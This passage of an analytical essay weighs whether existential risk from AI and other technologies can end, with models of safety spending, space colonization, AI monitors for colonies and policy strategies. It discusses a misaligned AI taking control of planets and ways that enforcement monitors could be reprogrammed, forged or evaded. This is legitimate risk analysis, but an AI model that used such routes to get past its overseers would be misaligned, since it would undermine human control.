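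Some weapons might have no defense. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a simple, cheap way to cause a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He calls such a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies people have. A cheap way to create a large black hole on Earth would qualify, though he finds that implausible. He thinks self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings are more plausible. Early organisms did something similar when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

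Nobody yet knows whether offense or defense would win overall. Defense looks most promising against threats that have to pass through something people control, such as a virus that spreads through a building's air, and least promising against anything that can grow faster than people can respond. Even if defense works against nearly everything, a single technology that it can't stop would leave humanity dependent on preventing anyone from using it. People would then have to stay vigilant permanently or trust machines to do it for them.

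### How a richer world could buy safety

Defense also depends on how much people are willing to spend on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology keeps making the world more dangerous, and ask whether growing wealth could still bring the danger down. In their model, A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume, and x is the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety. Consumption, C, is A times x, and the yearly hazard is

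h = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how quickly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. Since x equals C/A, the hazard is also

h = k × A^(α−β) × C^β.

If β is greater than α, a society that kept consumption fixed and devoted all its growth to safety would become safer over time. If β isn't greater than α, only consumption falling toward zero would prevent an eventual catastrophe.

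In the model, a poor society has urgent uses for its money, so the best policy at first is to spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises. Once growing wealth makes extra consumption less valuable, people start giving up some of it for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after economists' term for a quantity that rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

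Total risk stays finite only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption grows. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is consumption and γ measures how quickly that value falls. A sensible planner keeps the benefit of consuming 1% more equal to the harm from the extra risk. That benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the harm is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilization's future. When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as consumption grows while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard must shrink too. If γ is 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

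When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is slightly too slow to keep total risk finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard today is 0.1%. With these values, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

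Safety in this example is very expensive. Once people begin giving up consumption for safety, the share of their potential consumption that they keep falls by at least 1.2% a year, so after a century they are giving up at least 70% of it. Actual safety might cost much less. Using another study's estimate that $400 billion spent effectively over a decade would cut existential risk by about 5%, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate a β of at least 87. At that value, giving up a few percent of consumption would reduce risk a great deal. But the estimate covers the first and probably easiest measures, and later ones could cost far more.

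### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thought an earlier version of this model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, was probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he had several doubts about it. One was that risk in the model came from consumption. That makes sense for climate change but much less for AI or engineered viruses, which become more dangerous because technology advances, whether or not people consume more.

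The newer paper largely answers this objection. In its model, technology raises the hazard directly, and the curve still appears. But this result requires β to be greater than α, meaning that sacrifice can always reduce the hazard faster than technology raises it. A dominant recipe for ruin might violate that assumption, unless society could enforce a ban on it.

Thorstad also argued that safety research can be dangerous. Stopping a large asteroid would require new technology, which could also be used to steer one toward Earth. Ord, among others, thinks the military and mining uses of this technology would make it more dangerous than the asteroids. In the newer model, technology follows a single path, and α could include the harm that safety inventions do. The paper only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't model how people choose which technologies to develop.

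The last objection, that real societies don't spend optimally, still stands. Safety is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whether or not it pays, so each would like others to pay. Politicians also have little reason to protect people who aren't born yet. The planner in the model can be impatient, but must still act for the whole world.

The effect could be large. Suppose the planner in the example above counted only a twentieth of what a catastrophe would destroy, as the government of a country with 5% of the world's people might. The hazard at each level of technology would eventually be about eleven times as high (20^0.8). Total risk would still be finite, but even a fivefold increase in it would cut the chance of survival from 65% to 12%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite an argument that present spending is far from optimal.

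### Whether faster research shortens the danger

AI may soon do much of the world's research. If danger comes from having a given level of technology, moving through the dangerous levels faster means people are exposed for less time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival in their example by about 0.7 percentage points. Halting all technology for ten years would lower it by roughly the same amount, because it would add ten years at an annual risk of 0.1%. On those figures, a halt would be worthwhile if it made AI's arrival even a couple of percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe. Halting AI alone might lower the chance of survival by less, since other protective technologies could keep improving.

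The result changes if the danger comes from making discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so total risk stays the same. Doubling the speed doubles total risk if ζ is 2 and cuts total risk by 29% if ζ is 0.5. Stopping progress permanently is safest in this version because it prevents further dangerous discoveries.

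With optimal policy, faster progress can reduce total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because greater danger prompts more spending on safety. This result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

Defenses may also fail to keep pace. Suppose that 20 dangerous technologies would normally appear over a century, one every five years, and that each carries a 0.1% yearly risk until people have a defense against it. AI then compresses the century's research into ten years:

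| Pace of discovery | Pace of defense | Years of exposure, added up over all 20 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | Each defense takes five years | 100 | 90% |
| One every six months | Each takes six months | 10 | 99% |
| One every six months | Each takes five years, but people work on all of them at once | 100 | 90% |
| One every six months | Each takes five years, and people can work on only one at a time | 955 | 38% |

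AI-driven research could therefore shorten the dangerous period or make it much worse. AI may speed up both vaccine design and the research that makes new viruses possible, but it probably won't speed up building factories, passing laws and negotiating treaties as much. In software, AI has so far been much better at finding flaws than people have been at fixing them.

Nielsen expects superintelligence to greatly speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, though experiments and other bottlenecks would still slow some research. He writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not approaching. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "for progress there is no cure" and that safety would depend on a long sequence of small, correct decisions. Faster research would leave people less time for each decision, unless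 they could safely delegate some of them to AI.

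## Whether restraint can be enforced across space

Everyone who could build dangerous AI today lives on one planet, where governments can reach any data center within days. People may one day live on other worlds. Some writers think this would end the danger because no single disaster could reach everyone. Others think it would make the danger permanent because no authority could watch so many distant places and act in time.

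### Escape or endless conflict

Right after introducing the time of perils, Carl Sagan took a hopeful view of expansion into space. Thorstad quotes his conclusion that every surviving civilization has to become spacefaring, for the practical purpose of "staying alive". The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends a similar view in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that Earth's biosphere is a single system and therefore more fragile than many systems would be.

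The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space colonies would themselves create severe threats. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he worries most about nuclear weapons and asteroids deliberately steered at targets, and he wants humanity to stay on Earth for the foreseeable future. A critique in The Space Review replies that asteroids would make poor weapons, and that colonies would turn most existential threats into catastrophes humanity could survive.

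The philosopher Émile Torres built on Deudney's work with an argument that depends less on particular weapons. Torres's Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) predicts that distant populations will grow apart through evolution, self-modification and culture until they can no longer understand or trust one another. Each will arm itself in case the others attack, and this will alarm the others. On Earth a government can break such a spiral, but across space its police would arrive decades too late. Deterrence would also be unreliable, because a victim might not know who had attacked it or might not survive to retaliate. Torres called every second of delay in colonizing space "immensely desirable" in a journal article quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

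### How far an order from Earth can reach

As far as anyone knows, nothing travels faster than light, so distance sets a minimum delay on any central authority:

| Place | Signal, one way | Report and reply | Travel time for a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 6 to 9 months with present rockets |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 42 years at a tenth of light speed |
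| Gliese 581, one of Torres's examples | 20 years | 41 years | About 200 years at a tenth of light speed |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 10,000 years at a tenth of light speed |

An inspector at the nearest star who discovered a secret AI project would wait over eight years for instructions from Earth. Li Gan's model of a pause starts with a catch-up time of 12 months. If the project needed only that long to become unstoppable, instructions could arrive in time only within half a light-year of Earth, even if the inspector noticed the project on its first day. Every planet in the Solar System is well inside that distance, but no star except the Sun is.

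Even for a planet as close as Mars, governments on Earth could send orders much faster than they could send people to carry them out. Good opportunities to launch a ship there come only about every 26 months, so governments would have to station inspectors on Mars in advance, along with some means of shutting down its data centers.

Ćirković thinks delays of minutes or hours are trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those that ancient empires lived with, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more could have the effects Torres fears. The comparison with empires works for ordinary politics but is less reassuring about AI. Rome could lose a province and recover, and a rebellious governor needed a long time to raise an army and march on the capital. An AI project that becomes irreversible within a year would give a distant government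 no time to respond.

### Spare worlds and extra chances to fail

Suppose each colony has a chance p of being destroyed in any century, and disasters strike independently and stay local. The chance that all N colonies fail in the same century is p to the power N. If p is 10%, that chance is 1% for two colonies and one in a million for six. As long as survivors resettle lost colonies, adding two colonies for every tenfold increase in elapsed time t would make the hazard fall in proportion to 1/t². This would keep humanity's cumulative risk finite.

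The result is very different if a lapse in one colony destroys them all. Let q be the chance of such a lapse in each colony per year. The chance of at least one lapse in T years is

1 − (1 − q)^(N × T).

If each of 1,000 colonies had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of breaking restraint, the chance that at least one would do so within 1,000 years would be about 63%, compared with 0.1% for a single colony.

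A civilization could face both kinds of danger at once. This table combines a 10% chance per century of local destruction with the same one-in-a-million yearly chance of a lapse that destroys everyone:

| Colonies | All fail separately in one century | One lapse destroys all in one century | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 1% | 1% |
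| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In this example, four colonies are about 200 times safer than one, but a thousand are hardly safer than one. The safest number depends on the two starting risks, which nobody knows. Sagan and Torres could therefore both be right, but about different numbers of colonies and different dangers.

### Which kind of danger AI poses

An engineered virus would need a ship to reach another planet, but an AI could travel by radio. In *The Precipice*, Ord judged that the risks from disease, war and tyranny would be somewhat correlated across planets, while a misaligned AGI that affected one planet would probably affect them all.

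Thorstad objects that settling space helps mostly with natural risks. He also doubts that a machine able to take control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He grants that people spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia, which doesn't help someone who thinks the time of perils will be short.

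Matthew Rendall replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that a dangerous message can do harm only if someone receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and would cut off contact, perhaps with help from their own AI. Only a few would have to succeed. If ten colonies each had an independent 20% chance of staying isolated, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did.

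A reader of Rendall's essay objected that a hostile AI wouldn't need anyone to listen, because it could send a killer probe. Today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would be much easier to destroy than life on Earth. Rendall thought that an attacker would need strange motives to target such a colony and that distance should favor the defender.

Within the Solar System, the reader has the better argument. An AI that wanted Earth's resources would probably want those of Mars too, so ten colonies within its reach wouldn't have ten independent chances of surviving. Rendall's case is stronger for colonies around different stars, where an attack would take years to arrive. Ćirković expects defenders there to have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance and supplies. But he makes an exception for a huge imbalance in technology, and there would be one if a superintelligence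 attacked a colony with nothing comparable.

Isolation also prevents inspection, because nobody can check what a colony is building if it refuses all contact. If a colony's AI could threaten other stars, the colony best protected by isolation would also be the hardest for others to guard against.

Jordan Stone (2025) is more pessimistic still, arguing in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that even an aligned superintelligence couldn't protect a galaxy from a hostile one, because destruction will beat defense at the limits of technology. The clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone gives it a 50% chance of being physically possible. Stone concludes that some colony would eventually cause such a disaster, however small the chance that any one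 colony would.

Ćirković dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons as unreasonable speculation. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if converted entirely into energy. This is a good argument against the possibility of a giant bomb, but self-replicating machines could gather energy as they spread.

Stone's conclusion also assumes that the risk in each colony doesn't fall fast enough to limit the total risk. If the risk started at one in a million a year in each of 1,000 colonies and halved every fifty years, the total over all future time would be about 7%. But if people kept founding colonies and each new one began at the original level of risk, the total would grow without limit. To prevent this, new colonies would have to be as safe from the start as the old ones had become.

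### Six hours of the Sun's energy

Once expansion began, it could soon be too late to add rules. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people would develop AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia, and sketched a project like this:

- Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometer of solar panels. They mine the planet and put solar collectors into orbit around the Sun, which power more mining. After about 31 years they have taken Mercury apart.
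- Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. With the fusion rocket and fuel needed to slow down at the other end, it weighs 15 tons.
- Launchers send two probes toward each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of light speed.

The collectors would turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power, and the launchers would waste half of that. Even so, six hours of sunlight would supply enough energy for all 1.5 billion launches. This depends heavily on the payload being tiny. With a 500-ton machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a cautious upper limit, gathering the energy would take 11,400 years. They wanted to show that aliens could have done this, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any. They weren't predicting that humanity would do it.

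Calling such probes back would be difficult. If one left at 80% of light speed and Earth sent a radio order ten years later, the order would take 40 years to catch up, and the probe would stop only if its builders had designed it to respond to such orders. Slower expeditions would be less of a problem because, as Stone points out, later ships could overtake them. A ship moving at 1% of light speed would need about 420 years to reach the nearest star. A ship moving at 10% could leave 370 years later and still arrive first.

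### Enforcement that leaves with the ship

Since Earth couldn't police other stars, Stone wants the enforcer to travel with the settlers or ahead of them. It would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, see anyone who took one, and have the power to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or evade. Stone compares these requirements to a description of God and thinks they probably call for a superintelligence. Stone would ban interstellar travel until people had solved the problem.

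Every expedition might carry AI monitors that controlled its factories and computers and prevented anyone from building another starship without monitors of its own. Each colony could keep several copies of the monitors' original goals and compare them locally, as Finnveden and colleagues proposed for institutions on Earth. The monitors would then respond to a rogue project within minutes, however far the colony was from Earth.

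The monitors would also have to be free of faults before they left. If a fault appeared in the monitors at a colony 1,000 light-years away, Earth would learn of it after 1,000 years, and a correction would take another 1,000 years to arrive. By then the fault might have spread to every colony founded from that one.

Designers could let the monitors accept new instructions from Earth, but then anyone who captured the transmitter or forged its messages could reprogram all of them. If the monitors accepted no changes, a mistake in their instructions would last as long as they did. Neighboring colonies could instead vote on changes. If their stars were 10 light-years apart, a proposal and its answer would take 20 years, which might be fast enough for gradual reform but not for an emergency.

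The monitors would also have to be extremely reliable. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 years with 1,000 colonies, each colony's monitors could fail no more than about once in 100 million years, which nobody could show by testing. Using many different designs would keep one flaw from disabling all the monitors, but it would give settlers more chances to find a weak design.

Monitors could also fail by being too strict. Stone acknowledges that the plan sounds authoritarian, and wants the enforcer to prevent vast suffering as well as extinction. Stone also suggests a back door that would allow a galaxy-wide disaster if the enforcer failed to prevent such suffering. Anyone who found a way to trigger it would have the weapon the system was meant to keep from them.

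Ćirković argues against Torres that if diversity leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies can reach each other much more easily, a conclusion he finds repugnant. His objection is weaker against monitors that forbid only a few technologies and otherwise leave people free to live as they like, but settlers would have to trust the monitors never to interpret their task more broadly.

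### How far ahead this matters

The distance between stars won't determine whether humanity survives the next few decades of AI development. Forecasts on the website Metaculus that Stone cited in 2025 put the median date of the first interstellar mission at 2248, with a 25% chance that it leaves by 2116 and a 25% chance that it leaves after 2500. AI that automates research could bring the date much closer. A colony on Mars could be founded earlier, but orders from Earth could reach it within minutes.

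Anyone who claims that the danger can end permanently has to explain what happens after that first departure. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls colonizing space humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but finds that governments have made almost no progress in recent decades on how to govern it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives them a legal basis for stopping a launch. But it has no provisions on AI, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

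Leaving a few centuries later would hardly change which galaxies Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach, because the probes would travel for billions of years. But governments would have to enforce the ban on departures without a lapse, because a single unauthorized ship could start the expansion that the ban was meant to delay.

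## How the answer changes what is worth doing about AI risk

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows whether the danger can end. Their view on this affects how much they should spend to lower the risk now, and it has an even larger effect on what they should spend the money on.

### What one safer century is worth

Toby Ord and the researcher Tom Adamczewski built a simple model of the value of reducing existential risk, which Thorstad extends in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth

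v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, that comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and do nothing about later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that follows. The benefit is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, because a higher starting risk makes the reduction larger but shortens the expected future in the same proportion.

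This is awkward for anyone who thinks AI has made the world extremely dangerous and that the danger will last. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth only 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century. The same cut would be worth 0.5v if the value of each century grew linearly over time, and 4.5v if it grew quadratically.

Even 0.1v is a lot by ordinary standards. If the catastrophe would happen within the lifetimes of people now alive, cutting its probability from 20% to 18% would save about 160 million of them on average. At a cost of a trillion dollars, that is roughly $6,000 a life, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $10 million. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some of this work. A government therefore doesn't have to believe that the period of acute risk can end to spend heavily on AI risk.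 That belief matters more to a donor choosing between AI risk and malaria, because the best malaria charities save lives at a similar cost.

### When the danger passes quickly

The value rises sharply if the danger will soon be over. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a low level, s. Nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk now comes from the term

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

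Here f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and the last part is the value of the safe future. Thorstad calculates the total value of a 10% cut when r is 20%:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
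| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad gives the analogy of a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Many people who expect AI to end the danger expect it to do so this century. On that assumption, N is 1 and the top value rises to about 200v. Thorstad's paper leaves out AI, and *Space settlement and the time of perils* says this omission puts "a big asterisk" on his argument.

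The formula includes the level of later risk but not what keeps it low. Institutions that held the risk at 0.01% a century forever would be worth as much as an exit, minus the cost of running them. But if they lapsed in one century out of every hundred, on average, and the risk went back to 20% each time, the 160v would shrink to about 8v.

### What a small chance of an exit adds

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that the expected stakes can be high even if an exit is unlikely. Suppose the cut is worth 160v if an exit is coming, as in the table, and 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% forever. Someone who gives the exit a 1% chance should value the cut at about 1.7v, nearly all of it from the exit case. That case contributes more than half of the total as long as its probability is above about 1 in 1,600.

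*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar reply. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that the probability needn't be small, and quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

A reader of Chappell's essay objected that this, too, requires overconfidence, because anyone who gives a very long future a decent chance must also believe that the risk in some distant century will be almost zero. The reader later withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk can fall quite slowly. If it is 1/2 this century, 1/3 in the next, 1/4 in the one after, and so on, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is only about 0.1%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. Yet the expected number of centuries is infinite, because the small chances of very long futures add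 up without limit. So a high expected value is not evidence that the danger can end.

Thorstad replied to Chappell in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025, that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which somebody ties everyone up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. People rightly give that scenario far less than a 1% chance. The time of perils hypothesis is also demanding, at least in the versions that produce huge values. Risk must be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

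He also warned that the small-chance argument gets weaker each time it is used. In the example above, a 1% chance of an exit reduces 160v to 1.6v. If there is also only a 10% chance that the long future would be worth having, the value falls to 0.16v, hardly more than the 0.1v available with no exit. Advocates often assume far larger future populations, which leaves room for more such doubts, but they then have to defend those assumptions too.

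Chappell replied that he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works and hadn't tried to defend the figure. He also thought the carols were much less credible than a lasting fall in risk. That seems right, since most people want to avoid catastrophe and will keep trying to, whereas nobody is working toward endless carols. But Thorstad is also right that the 1% needs an argument.

If all 18 premises in Rethink Priorities' story about AI were necessary and independent, giving each a 50% chance would make the whole story 0.0004% likely, and giving each a 75% chance would make it 0.56% likely. The break-even figure of 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06%, lies between these results, so modest differences of opinion about each premise can put people on opposite sides of it.

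Only five of the premises describe how an aligned AI would keep the risk low. It would have to be capable of dealing with the other existential risks, stop misaligned AI, remain aligned, and stay out of the hands of bad actors, and there would have to be no fatal surprises. If each premise had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. Even if there were only a 10% chance that anyone would build such an AI, the result would be 0.3%, still above break-even. This estimate is poor because the premises overlap and nobody knows their probabilities, but it suggests that the chance of aligned AI ending the period of acute risk is too large to ignore.

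### When a small chance favors a gamble

The small-chance argument can also support something much more alarming than extra spending on safety. Suppose a group could launch a powerful AI now with a 20% risk of immediate catastrophe. If an exit exists, the launch brings the later risk down to 0.001% a year. If none exists, the risk afterwards is 0.2% a year. The alternative is to rely on institutions that hold the risk at 0.05% a year indefinitely:

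| | Expected years of survival if an exit exists | If none exists | Chance of lasting 500 years if an exit exists | If none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80,000 | 400 | 80% | 29% |
| Rely on institutions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 78% | 78% |

Someone who wants to maximize humanity's expected lifespan should launch if the chance that an exit exists is above about 2%, but someone who wants humanity to last at least 500 years should launch only if it is above about 97%. If the chance is 2%, launching would cut the probability of lasting 500 years from 78% to 30%.

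The table leaves out a better plan, which is to delay the launch. Suppose the institutions hold the risk down for 50 years while researchers work on alignment, and their work halves the danger of the launch. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 88%, compared with 80% for launching now. Researchers may also learn in the meantime whether an exit exists. In this example, even someone who cares only about the very long run should prefer to wait, provided the institutions work and nobody else launches first. People who think a rival is about to launch will find this much less persuasive.

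### What each strategy costs if the belief behind it is wrong

Most strategies for AI risk do some good whether or not the danger can end, but how much they do depends heavily on the answer:

| Strategy | If an exit is within reach | If people must manage the danger forever |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated bet on one aligned system | Might end the danger within decades | Wins a lead that the winner must keep defending |
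| Temporary halt | Gives researchers time to make the exit safer | Gives governments time to build institutions |
| Tight limits on access | Keep others from causing a disaster first | Slow the spread, at a rising cost |
| Resilience and defense | Help people survive until the exit | Limit the damage from attacks and accidents year after year |
| Lasting institutions | Matter until the exit, then much less | Determine how low the risk stays |

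The concentrated bet does the most harm if it is wrong. If the period of acute risk can't end, the bet's backers will have alarmed rival countries and given one group enormous power, and that group will have to suppress everyone else indefinitely. The bet can also fail even if the period can end. Rethink Priorities notes that to keep an AI aligned, developers may have to limit its abilities, which could leave it too weak to deal with the other dangers.

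Critics of this strategy often object that believing in a single decisive exit excuses drastic acts. If one project could save the whole future, its supporters may feel entitled to deceive the public or sabotage competitors. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, makes a version of this objection to the idea that a team with aligned AI should forcibly shut down every other project. Critch thinks the arguments for the idea are flawed and that it harms the institutions that adopt it. Casper has a similar worry.

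The charge is a fair warning about how people behave, but the belief itself doesn't justify such acts. If saving the future is worth almost any sacrifice, an act that raises the risk of catastrophe is correspondingly bad. Drastic acts are also especially dangerous when many groups could carry them out. If ten groups each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that such an act was justified, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them did.

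In Thorstad's model, a halt does little harm if the period of acute risk can end. At a background risk of 20% a century, ten more years of danger lower the chance of reaching safety by about 2%. A ten-year halt would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful exit from 50% to a little over 51%, leaving aside the people who would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the period cannot end, the only benefits of a halt are the reduction in risk while it lasts and whatever people build during it. The worst mistake would be to spend the halt waiting for a final solution to alignment and have no inspectors or laws ready when it ended.

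Tight limits on access depend on governments being able to keep the number of dangerous developers small for long enough. If the technology spreads anyway, honest users will have lost years of benefits, and defenders may have had less practice with the tools attackers now have. The limits also do nothing about recklessness among the few developers who keep access, and they leave fewer outsiders able to notice it.

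Resilience and defense measures such as better vaccines, cleaner air and quicker software repairs would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, so money spent on them is rarely wasted. But relying on them alone would be a mistake, because they may not stop a superintelligent system from taking control.

Lasting institutions are worth far more than short-lived ones. In the model with a constant 20% risk, cutting the risk by 90% in this century alone is worth 0.9v, while cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45v. An institution that removed all risk for three centuries and then collapsed would be worth only 3v. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today will last, or have successors, for millions of years. If the period of acute risk can end after all, the cost of having built such institutions is mostly the expense of running them, unless their rules have become so entrenched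 that they block a safe way to end it.

People who expect to manage the danger forever face the opposite criticism, that their belief excuses complacency because there will always be another chance to get it right. Even a risk of 0.1% a year, which can sound well managed, adds up to almost 10% over a century. Institutions also take time to become competent. If humanity has a few decades at most, as one commenter predicted, a regulator that needs forty years to learn its job will be too late.

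The charge doesn't fit Casper, who wants governments to start building expertise, demand more transparency from developers and prepare for disasters now. It better fits people who use "ongoing management" as a reason never to stop any particular project. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what test result or accident would lead them to stop one.

### Steps that make sense either way

Barnett recommends five things governments could do now so that they can still restrain AI later, should they want to:

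- Find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Small buyers would be encouraged to rent computing power from large data centers instead of owning chips.
- Keep chipmaking concentrated, by selling the equipment for it only to countries that would probably accept inspections.
- Pay for ways of monitoring chips that can distinguish training a model from running one, and that can withstand tampering by a government.
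- Make AI companies report their models' capabilities, their stocks of chips and any serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Governments could also station inspectors permanently at the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.
- Have the United States and China exchange information about their large data centers and the abilities of their unreleased models.

None of this would stop AI development. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same mechanisms as halting it. Someone who thinks the period of acute risk can end could use those mechanisms to hold off rivals until an aligned system was ready, and someone who doesn't could keep using them to catch reckless developers.

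Governments can stop tracking chips if tracking proves unnecessary, but if they start too late, they may be unable to find the chips. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that governments will want to restrain AI within ten years, and that doing so would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. Keeping that option open would then lower the expected risk by one percentage point, as long as the option would otherwise disappear.

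Barnett describes the downsides as relatively small, which is more plausible for some of the measures than for others. Concentrated chipmaking gives a few countries power over everyone else, which will worry people who fear a monopoly on AI more than its spread. Steering small buyers away from owning chips would make them dependent on a few large companies. Governments may also want to keep tracking systems after the reason for them is gone.

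Reporting capabilities and incidents is much less burdensome and takes little away from anyone. Barnett warns that existing tests miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into levels of risk, so governments wouldn't know from the reports exactly when to act. But reporting would at least make it harder for a company to build a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing about it.
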